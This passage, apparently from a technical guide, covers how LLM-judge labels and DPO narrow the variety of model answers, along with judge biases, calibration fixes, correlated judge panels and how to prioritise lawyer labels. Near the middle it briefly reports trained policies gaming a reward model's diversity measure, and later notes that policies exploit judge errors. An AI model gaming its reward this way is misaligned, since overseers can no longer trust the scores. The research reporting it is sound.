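But the two lines also differed in how much of the base model's variety they had left before DPO, 38% for the Think model and 62% for the Instruct model. If nearly all of a policy's answers are already alike, DPO can't make them much more so. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the difference in how much variety the two lines lost better than the preference data does. Even relative to what was left, though, the Instruct line lost more, 37% compared with about 11%. The Instruct pairs also included longer conversations and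 came from models with their reasoning mode turned off. Any of these differences could have contributed.

Training on pairs that no judge labeled can also make a model's answers more alike, because DPO can exaggerate small differences between answers, as it did with bold headings. To isolate the judge's effect, a researcher would have to train the same Instruct SFT model twice on the same pairs, once with the judge's labels and once with labels from another source.

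Some of the lost variety was harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity again among only the correct answers. The table shows how much of the drop came from removing wrong answers and how much remained among the correct ones.

| Task | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers more alike |
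|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | more than 90% | less than 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 62% | 38% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 36–43% | 57–64% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 17% | 83% |

No such check exists for stories or contested questions, where variety matters most. On PRISM, which includes prompts about controversial topics, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both lines. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety in stories but wrote no better stories than the base model.

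*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) argues that a measure of variety should count only good answers. By that measure, models had more variety after preference training than before it. Suppose a base model writes 30 usable letters in 100 attempts, 25 of them different, and a trained model writes 80, of which 40 are different. The trained model repeats itself more, but it gives a tenant more usable letters to choose from. The paper reports this pattern for programs, where preference training tended to produce more duplicates among the good answers, but enough additional good answers that the number of different ones still rose.

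*The Alignment Tax* (2026) studied Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then with DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where the preference labels came from GPT-4's scores. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those that shared many words. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO.

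The paper calls DPO the main cause because the share of questions with only one group rose at that stage from 1.5% (three questions) to 4.0% (eight questions). But SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups by almost exactly the same amount.

### How alike are different models?

*Artificial Hivemind* argues that people often can't make up for one model's loss of variety by turning to another, because different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the researchers plotted 1,250 metaphors about time, they saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and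 the other to a weaver.

For comparison, the paper reports a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers to different prompts. But a paragraph about a new religion and one about oxygen have almost nothing in common, so we can't infer much from this about how similar two answers to the same question would normally be.

For a harder comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) took answers from 43 of the original study's models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase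 variety. This is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the two clusters when they had Claude Fable 5 record what each metaphor compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the 43 models' answers and weaving in only 3.3%, followed by a long list of rare comparisons. The answers were still concentrated, but around one dominant idea instead of two. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, since it was among the least varied of twelve topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' own tests with newer models.

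They also criticise the lack of a comparison with human answers, because the river is a very old metaphor for time and people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but suspected that a language model had written most of them, so they didn't use them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems by using single words and older human data. Parikh asked 105 models to name one item in each of 96 categories, eight times per category. One-word answers either match or don't, so Parikh didn't need a measure of similarity. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word.

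For 20 of the categories, earlier research had recorded the first example American students thought of. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named their own. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and they were a narrow group tested around 2004. It is still better evidence than a similarity score that different models give similar answers, at least when the answers are very short.

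### Sameness before preference training

A judge can't be the original cause of models' similarity if they are already alike before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured similarity after each training stage in two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Schaeffer and colleagues found scores of about 0.7 for different ideas, so a score at that level doesn't prove much by itself, and the small increases at the later stages are more informative.

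Fortier and colleagues then asked whether SFT creates favourite answers or reveals ones that the base model already has. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 general examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The model still developed clear favourites for most of the five topics they tested. Adding a single example of a topic's most common metaphor raised its share to between 48% and 92%. A single example of the sixth most common metaphor gave it a share of only 1% to 12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, but the model did start using that metaphor after five to seven copies. SFT can therefore introduce a new favourite, but it needs more examples to do so.

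The base models gave the same most common answers when prompted like assistants. Llama 3.1 8B wrote varied metaphors about time when given a plain prompt, but 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river when the prompt began with a cheerful offer to help.

This pattern fits the formula for typicality bias, which raises existing probabilities to a power and so favours answers that were already more likely. Removing the bias from the labels wouldn't remove the starting model's own preference for those answers, so the policy would at best stay as concentrated as that model.

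Parikh's results by training stage also point to SFT. The table shows how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the rise at SFT comes from the models learning to answer the question at all. To allow for this, Parikh compared the probabilities each base model gave to about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the usual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, versus 17% by chance.

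But the word "serendipity" doesn't fit this account. The largest Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, the SFT version chose it 14% of the time, and DPO then halved that share. Evidently, particular training examples can matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

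Fine-tuning can also widen a model's range if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it is supposed to represent:

R = chance that two answers from the model match / chance that two answers from people match

If people choose among three replies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two of their answers match 38% of the time. If a model chooses among the same replies with probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%, two of its answers match 64% of the time. R is the model's match rate divided by people's, which here is 1.7. An R of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

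The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, which were measured by similarity instead of exact match, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the typical ratio towards 1 whether it started above or below.

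These models were trained to imitate many people's answers, whereas preference training rewards whichever answer is preferred. The tenancy-law team might use the method to restore some variety before DPO, but training on a biased judge's labels could remove it again.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on human labels and on a judge's labels for the same pairs, then compared how varied the resulting models' answers were. The claim that judges' labels reduce variety more than human labels do is therefore only a plausible inference from judges' preferences.

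Results from models trained at least partly on judges' labels are mixed. The Instruct line of Olmo 3 lost a good deal of variety during DPO, and Zephyr lost a little. Tülu 3, whose preference data relied on GPT-4o's scores, gave the most common one-word answer slightly less often after DPO. None of these studies included the same model trained on human labels, and those labels might have reduced its variety just as much.

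Lee and colleagues compared a policy trained on human labels with one trained on a model's labels, but they measured quality and length, not variety. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) also trained policies on human and simulated labels, and had people compare each policy's answers with a reference model's. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. A third, trained on labels from simulated annotators, won 43%, about the same as the SFT model it started from. The choice of labels affected quality, but policies with equal win rates can differ greatly in how varied their answers are.

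The missing experiment would have to compare a policy trained on the judge's labels with one trained on people's labels at the same distance from the starting model, and preferably at the same quality. A judge that almost always agrees with itself produces larger reward gaps than people who disagree with each other, so with the same β its policy would move further from the starting model. That extra movement might be the only reason its answers were less varied.

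Developers also can't rely on the judge used in training to measure how varied the trained model's answers are. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) used a Qwen model to reward policies for solving mathematics problems in different ways. A GPT judge that wasn't used in training rated these policies' solutions as less varied than Qwen did, but it rated solutions from policies that hadn't trained on Qwen's reward as more varied than Qwen did. The trained policies had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different to Qwen but used much the same methods.

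The tenancy-law team could run a small version with the pairs its lawyers have already labelled, training one copy of its SFT model on the lawyers' labels and another on the judge's labels for the same pairs. Each policy would then write 16 letters for each of a few dozen open requests, and a lawyer who didn't know which policy had written them would count how many were meaningfully different. A thousand audited pairs may be too few to change either policy much, in which case similar counts would be only weak evidence that the two sets of labels affect variety equally.

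## Reducing judge bias and keeping variety in the data

Nobody has yet measured how much variety is lost by using a judge's labels instead of people's, but the tenancy-law team can still take precautions with the answers it collects, the judge, the labels and the training. Fixing one of these usually doesn't fix the others, so the team will probably need more than one precaution.

### Where variety helps and where it doesn't

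Many requests are harder to classify than a letter about a broken boiler, which can vary, or a deposit deadline, which can't. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by what counts as a meaningful difference between two answers. Six are shown here, and the other two are random choices, such as dice rolls, and open design problems.

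| Kind of task | Example | Useful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method with the same result |
| Facts about history or society | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
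| Creative writing | A riddle | Another tone, genre or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A gift for Mother's Day | Another point of view |

Asking for variety on every task introduces errors. When Jain and colleagues raised the sampling temperature or asked for "diverse" answers regardless of the task, models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. When the prompt described the kind of difference that suited the task, three commercial models gave a single answer to these questions. The same approach produced two or three different methods on mathematics problems, which the general request had failed to do.

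The model has to recognise the category first. Commercial models did so about 85% of the time, but open models only about half the time. The tenancy-law team could instead have a lawyer sort its common types of question, and use the methods for increasing variety only on open-ended questions.

### Collecting more varied answers

A judge can only choose among the answers it is given. Sampling answers from several model families can widen the choice, but different models often give similar answers, so five families may add much less than five times the variety. If one family usually wins, the model being trained may learn that family's formatting and phrasing habits along with whatever made its answers better. The team should check that each family's answers win some pairs and lose others.

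Zhang and colleagues, who traced the loss of variety to typicality bias, propose verbalized sampling, which needs only one model. The user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. To get 30 letters, the team would ask six times for five letters with probabilities, instead of asking 30 times for one.

A trained model asked for one joke about coffee tends to tell its most likely joke. If it is asked for several jokes with their probabilities, its most likely response is a set that resembles the range it learned in pretraining. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus. When it was asked for just one state, it kept choosing California and Texas.

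The table gives average semantic diversity, on a scale where 100 is the maximum.

| | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities | The same, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Asking a model for five answers at once, each with a probability, produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Asking for a list of five without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. The probabilities mattered more when human raters judged stories. On a four-point scale of difference, raters gave 2.74 to stories requested one at a time, 2.76 to those from a plain list and 3.06 to those from a list with probabilities.

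Verbalized sampling increased variety more in larger models. Its basic version lowered quality scores somewhat, especially for smaller models. The version with reasoning largely avoided this. The method also works on models that seem to have lost their variety. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 23.8% of its base model's diversity in poems when prompted directly, but 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

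The team would have to separate the five letters and store each with the tenant's original request, since that is the prompt the policy will receive. Verbalized sampling also doesn't change the judge's preferences, so the judge may still pick the most conventional of the five letters every time.

### Comparing remedies for the judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several remedies on the same pairs with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the five judges' average agreement with the reference labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar.

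| Method | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric and reasoning in both orders, same tie rule | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The tie rule explains much of the difference between the benchmarks. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while four of the five judges did so on only 3% or 4% when simply asked for a verdict, so the ties the rule added often matched a human label. Every LLMBar pair has a clear winner, so an added tie is always an error. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as described earlier, would keep weak preferences that the rule discards.

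On MT-Bench, the combined method in the last row raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no clear difference to GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the comparison, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per pair.

Better agreement didn't always mean less bias. Soumik also showed the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one with headings, bold text and lists, and one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97%. Soumik measures this bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, it fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the combined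 method, it was 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini.

None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge. Reasoning even gave GPT-4o a preference for padded answers, raising its length-bias score from −0.04 to 0.26. A team that adopts a method because it raises agreement should therefore measure each bias again.

For formatting, Soumik suggests the simpler fix of putting both answers in the same format before the judge reads them. The team could strip out the headings and lists. The judge then can't reward formatting for its own sake, but it also can't reward a numbered list that would help a tenant follow the steps of a complaint.

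Yang and colleagues train the judge partly on versions of the same response pair that differ in order, length or format. On one test, the full training raised agreement with human labels by 7.2 percentage points, but the gain was only 1.1 points smaller without the stage aimed at bias.

### Correcting the judge's confidence group by group

Another approach corrects the judge's confidence afterwards, without changing the judge. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, people agree with 70% of the verdicts to which it gives 70% confidence. But a judge can be calibrated on average while being overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to its choice on 200 pairs, and people agree with 140 of those choices. They might agree with 60 of the 100 choices that favored the longer answer and 80 of the 100 that favored the shorter one.

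The judge is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones, even though its overall figure is right. Multicalibration requires its confidence to match people's choices within each group and at each confidence level. Here, the correction would change 0.70 to 0.60 for long answers and to 0.80 for short ones. When a pair is close, the correction can change the winner, for example by lowering the judge's confidence in a long answer from 0.55 to 0.45.

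*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that learns to correct the judge's confidence using pairs labelled by people. It takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ, then looks for groups of pairs where the confidence is consistently too high or too low. The method doesn't require people to specify these groups in advance.

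The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for the model family that wrote the answers. The best results from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. CaLLM has an advantage over methods such as averaging over both orders because it learns from human labels and they don't. But it also beat methods that use human labels to learn a single correction for all pairs.

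Naming a known bias still helps. When the researchers told CaLLM which answer was longer, the remaining length error fell by another 32% on average.

CaLLM's main limitation is the number of human labels available. It left a position error of 2.8% on the largest dataset, which has 73,900 pairs, and 13.4% on MT-Bench, which has 709. The tenancy-law team's set of 1,000 audited pairs is much closer in size to MT-Bench, and the team would have to keep some of those pairs for testing. Corrections for rare groups, such as eviction questions, would be the least reliable. CaLLM also treats people's choices as correct, so if the lawyers favour conventional letters, the corrected labels will reflect that preference.

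### What a panel of judges adds

The team could also have several judges label each pair and take the majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they always err on the same pairs, the majority is still right on only 80%, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

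Real panels fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

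The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. A team needs human labels to identify the best judge, but it also needs them to check a panel.

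Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and the majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs. On 300 safety pairs, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

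A correlation of 0.56 would lower the majority's accuracy in the earlier example from 89.6% to 84% if the three judges gave one shared verdict on 56% of pairs and judged the rest independently.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a strong judge and a small open one. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the majority's accuracy on RewardBench only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges make more mistakes of their own.

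Some teams keep only the pairs on which most judges agree. Hossain and colleagues point out that shared errors pass through this filter into the training data. The filter may also reduce variety, since it keeps pairs where the judges' shared tastes favor the same answer and drops close calls, where both answers may be good. A panel can still help a team find doubtful pairs, even if it can't settle them. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't.

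### Keeping ties and close calls

Forcing a winner between two equally good letters gives the policy a reason to stop writing one of them. With a soft label p in favour of answer A, the DPO loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores and σ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p. For a tie, p is 0.5 and the best d is 0, so the policy keeps the starting model's odds between the two letters. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the best d is 0.41, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 58. For a plain win, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as d grows, so there is no limit on how far the odds can shift.

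Forcing the judge to pick a winner when answers are tied does the most harm if it consistently favours one kind of answer, such as the more heavily formatted one. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that treat similarly preferred answers as ties.

Most of Soumik's judges rarely used the tie option, so the team could instead count a pair as a tie when its averaged soft label falls between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. It could then adjust these limits until ties are about as common as they are among the lawyers' labels. This works best with verdicts given without reasoning, which are usually less extreme, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If the judge gives conventional letters 0.7 against equally good unusual ones, those pairs fall outside the limits and the bias stays in the data.

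### Training on unusual good answers

Ordinary DPO data often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO, the method introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then uses the most unusual good answer as the winner and the most common kind of poor answer as the loser.

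Suppose the policy writes ten letters with scores from 2 to 10. A threshold of 25% of that range is 2 points, so letters that score 8 or more count as good and those that score 4 or less count as poor. Ordinary DPO would choose the letter that scores 10 and reject the one that scores 2, while DivPO might choose an unusual letter that scores 8.3 and reject a typical one that scores 3.5. With a threshold of zero, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO. The team can measure how unusual a letter is by its probability under the policy, by how rare its words are in the pool, or by asking a language model.

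Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to invent a random person, the original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After DivPO, the names, cities and occupations were up to 45.6% more diverse than after a version of DPO that also samples new answers during training, and they scored higher on a reward model. In a story task, which required only five keywords, diversity rose by 74.6% with a similar win rate. Both tasks are much simpler than writing a legal letter.

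DivPO still depends on the reward model. If typicality bias lowers a good but unusual letter's score to 7.5, that letter misses the threshold and can't be chosen as the preferred response.

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies each answer's quality by its difference from the other answers to the same prompt. A letter with a quality of 0.7 and a difference of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.63, while one with a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.5 gets only 0.40. A letter with a quality of 0 gets no reward, however unusual it is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains models for both quality and variety, using a method called DARLING. On models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, DARLING achieved higher win rates and more variety than the methods it was compared with.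 In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's measure of variety with one that depends on the task, which increased useful differences and let them discourage variety where only one answer is right.

### Watching for sameness

Before training, the team can look for problems by comparing the winning and losing answers in its labels. If 60% of winning letters open with the same phrase and only 40% of losing ones do, the policy will probably learn to use that phrase more. Small differences matter because DPO can exaggerate them.

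After that, the team needs a fixed set of prompts, with both open requests and questions that have one answer. Before training and after each round, the policy should answer every prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings.

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| First few words of each letter | One opening spreads across unrelated requests |
| Headings, lists and length | Most letters take the same format |
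| Repeated phrases | A stock phrase appears much more often than in the previous round |
| Number of different letters per request | The average falls while quality stays the same |
| Dates and sums in questions with one answer | The policy gives more than one |

The team can count different letters using a judge that accounts for the differences that matter for the task. On 105 pairs of answers, such judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of 11 annotators, compared with 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.63 for one based on vocabulary. In creative writing, however, the embedding measure (0.79) did better than two of the three judges (0.67 and 0.74), although each category had only 15 pairs. For letters, it makes sense to use both a judge and the embedding measure, and to have a lawyer read a few sets.

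Fifty open requests should be enough to detect a large change. If the change in the number of different letters has a standard deviation of 2 across requests, the margin of error for the average change is about 0.6 letters.

More variety isn't always better, since Skobelev and colleagues found that some models' answers vary more than people's do. The variety among letters written by several lawyers for the same requests would be a sensible target. Variety can drop at different stages in different models, so the team should measure it after SFT and after each round of preference training.

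If one opening starts to spread, the team should correct the labels and repeat the round from the earlier model. It could remove some of the pairs in which only the winner uses that opening, or add pairs in which both letters do. If the team continues from the new model, the next set of letters will already be more alike, and the judge will have fewer alternatives.

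## Deciding which pairs people should label first

At about $17 a label, the tenancy-law team can pay lawyers to check only a small share of its pairs. A lawyer's label improves the data only where the judge's label was wrong, so the team should start with pairs where a mistake is likely or would do a lot of harm. The judge's own output can help the team find these pairs, but not when the judge is both wrong and confident.

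### What 1,500 labels can correct

Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 pairs. It is confident on 7,000 of them and agrees with people on 92% of those, which leaves 560 errors. It is unsure about the other 3,000 and agrees with people on 62% of them, which leaves 1,140 errors. The team can buy 1,500 labels from lawyers for about $25,500.

| How the team spends 1,500 labels | Errors corrected | Errors left |
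|---|---|---|
| All on unsure pairs | 570 | 1,130 |
| All on random pairs | 255 | 1,445 |
| 300 on random pairs, then 1,200 on unsure ones | 507 | 1,193 |

Having lawyers label the pairs the judge is unsure about corrects more than twice as many errors as having them label random pairs. But then no lawyer reads the pairs the judge is confident about, so all 560 errors in those pairs stay in the data. The team also wouldn't notice if the judge's accuracy on those pairs fell from 92% to 80%.

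The mixed plan corrects 63 fewer labels in exchange for this information. About 210 of its 300 random pairs will be ones the judge is confident about, enough to measure an 8% error rate to within about 4 percentage points. A lawyer would find around 17 errors among them. If several involve the same outdated notice period, the team can give the judge the right rule and rerun it on every similar question, which could correct far more than 63 labels.

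### A rule for ordering the queue

Several signals can help the team predict which labels are wrong.

| Signal | How the team gets it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The soft label, averaged over both orders, is near 0.5 | Reasoning before the verdict pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1 |
| Verdict changes with order | The judge sees each pair twice | A judge can make the same mistake in both orders |
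| Judges disagree | A second judge labels the pair | Judges share many errors |
| Unfamiliar prompt | The question is unlike those the judge has answered correctly | The team needs some checked labels first |

The cost of a wrong label matters too. A mistake about an eviction deadline could lose a tenant their home, while a mistake about tone does little harm. A simple rule combines the two:

priority = chance that the judge's label is wrong × cost of a wrong label

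The team can estimate the chance that the judge is wrong by counting the signals each pair in its audit sample shows and calculating the judge's error rate for each count. Suppose the rate is 6% with no signals, 20% with one and 40% with two or more, and a lawyer rates the harm from an error at 5 for eviction questions and 1 for differences in tone. An eviction pair with no signals gets a priority of 0.06 × 5 = 0.30, which puts it ahead of a tone pair with one signal (0.20) but behind a tone pair with two (0.40).

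Choosing which examples people should label is called active learning. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that it usually assumes that each example has one true label, that annotators give that label without error, and that every label costs the same. The third assumption is easy to relax by dividing each example's priority by the minutes a lawyer is likely to need to label it.

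The first assumption causes more trouble. If lawyers are evenly split over two letters, the judge may reasonably be unsure, change its verdict with the order and disagree with a second judge. The rule would put this pair at the front of the queue, where one lawyer's choice would replace a sensible soft label of 0.5. The team should take such pairs out of the queue and keep their soft labels, or have several people label a few of them.

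### Trust or Escalate

The rule puts pairs in order but doesn't show which of the judge's labels are safe to accept. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set that limit using a statistical guarantee. Their method has five steps:

1. People label a random set of pairs, called the calibration set. The main experiments used 500.
2. The judge reads five examples of one annotator's choices and predicts which answer that annotator would prefer in a new pair. It repeats this for five annotators. The average of the five probabilities gives both the verdict and the judge's confidence in it.
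3. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and uses the calibration set to find the confidence threshold that meets it.
4. The judge labels each new pair if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold.
5. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no label. The team can then send it to a person.

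If the five simulated annotators choose answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7.

The simulation corrects some of the judge's overconfidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers, GPT-4's own probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 points for the simulated annotators. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the error rose only to 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging over several prompts, which a team can do without records of individual annotators' choices.

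To set the threshold, the method starts near 1 and works downwards. At each step, it counts the calibration pairs above the threshold (n) and those on which the judge and people disagree (k). It then calculates a cautious estimate of the true disagreement rate:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n pairs if the true rate is R, and δ is the accepted risk that the calibration set is misleading. Suppose the target is 90% agreement, so R⁺ can be at most 10%, and δ is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.85, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 pairs, or 6%. R⁺ is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.80, it disagrees on 20 of 260, or 7.7%, but R⁺ is just over 10%, so the method stops and keeps 0.85.

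### The guarantee and its limits

If α is the share of disagreements the user will tolerate, the guarantee is

P(verdict matches the human label, given that a judge accepts the pair) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set. If several people labelled a pair, the human label is their majority choice. With three judges, each threshold uses δ/3, so that the total risk is no more than δ. The proof assumes that the calibration pairs are independent random draws from the same distribution as the pairs the judges will label.

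Jung and colleagues tested the method with three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 1,000 random splits of the data. With δ at 0.1, at least 90% of the runs should meet the target.

| | Reddit summaries, 90% target | Chat answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judges accepted | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Accepted verdicts that came from GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |
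| Runs that met the target using GPT-4 alone, with the target as the threshold | 42.0% | 0.1% |

The method met its targets but left many pairs unlabelled. At the acceptance rate for summaries, the tenancy-law team would have about 22,000 of 50,000 pairs left to label, and lawyers would charge about $377,000 to label them all. The team would have to choose a lower target, drop pairs, or have lawyers label only those with the highest priority.

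The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted pairs. That average can be high even when agreement is low on one group of questions, and it changes with the mix of questions. Suppose accepted verdicts match lawyers' choices on 65% of eviction questions and 95% of all others. If eviction questions make up 10% of the accepted pairs, the average is 92%, which meets a 90% target. If a new law then raises their share to 40%, the average falls to 83%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new pairs come from a different distribution.

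Changing the models that wrote the answers did less damage. Jung and colleagues also took the calibration pairs from one group of chat models and the test pairs from another. The method still met each target in more than 90% of runs, although the judges accepted fewer pairs (55.4%) at the 85% target. But the questions came from the same source, and the test didn't include a new topic, a change in the law or a policy that had trained on the judge's labels. The last is especially risky because a policy learns to exploit its judge's errors.

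The team should therefore set new thresholds after each round of training, using the fresh audit sample it needs anyway. It can't set them from the lawyers' labels in the priority queue, because those pairs aren't a random sample.

### Whether people do better on the pairs they receive

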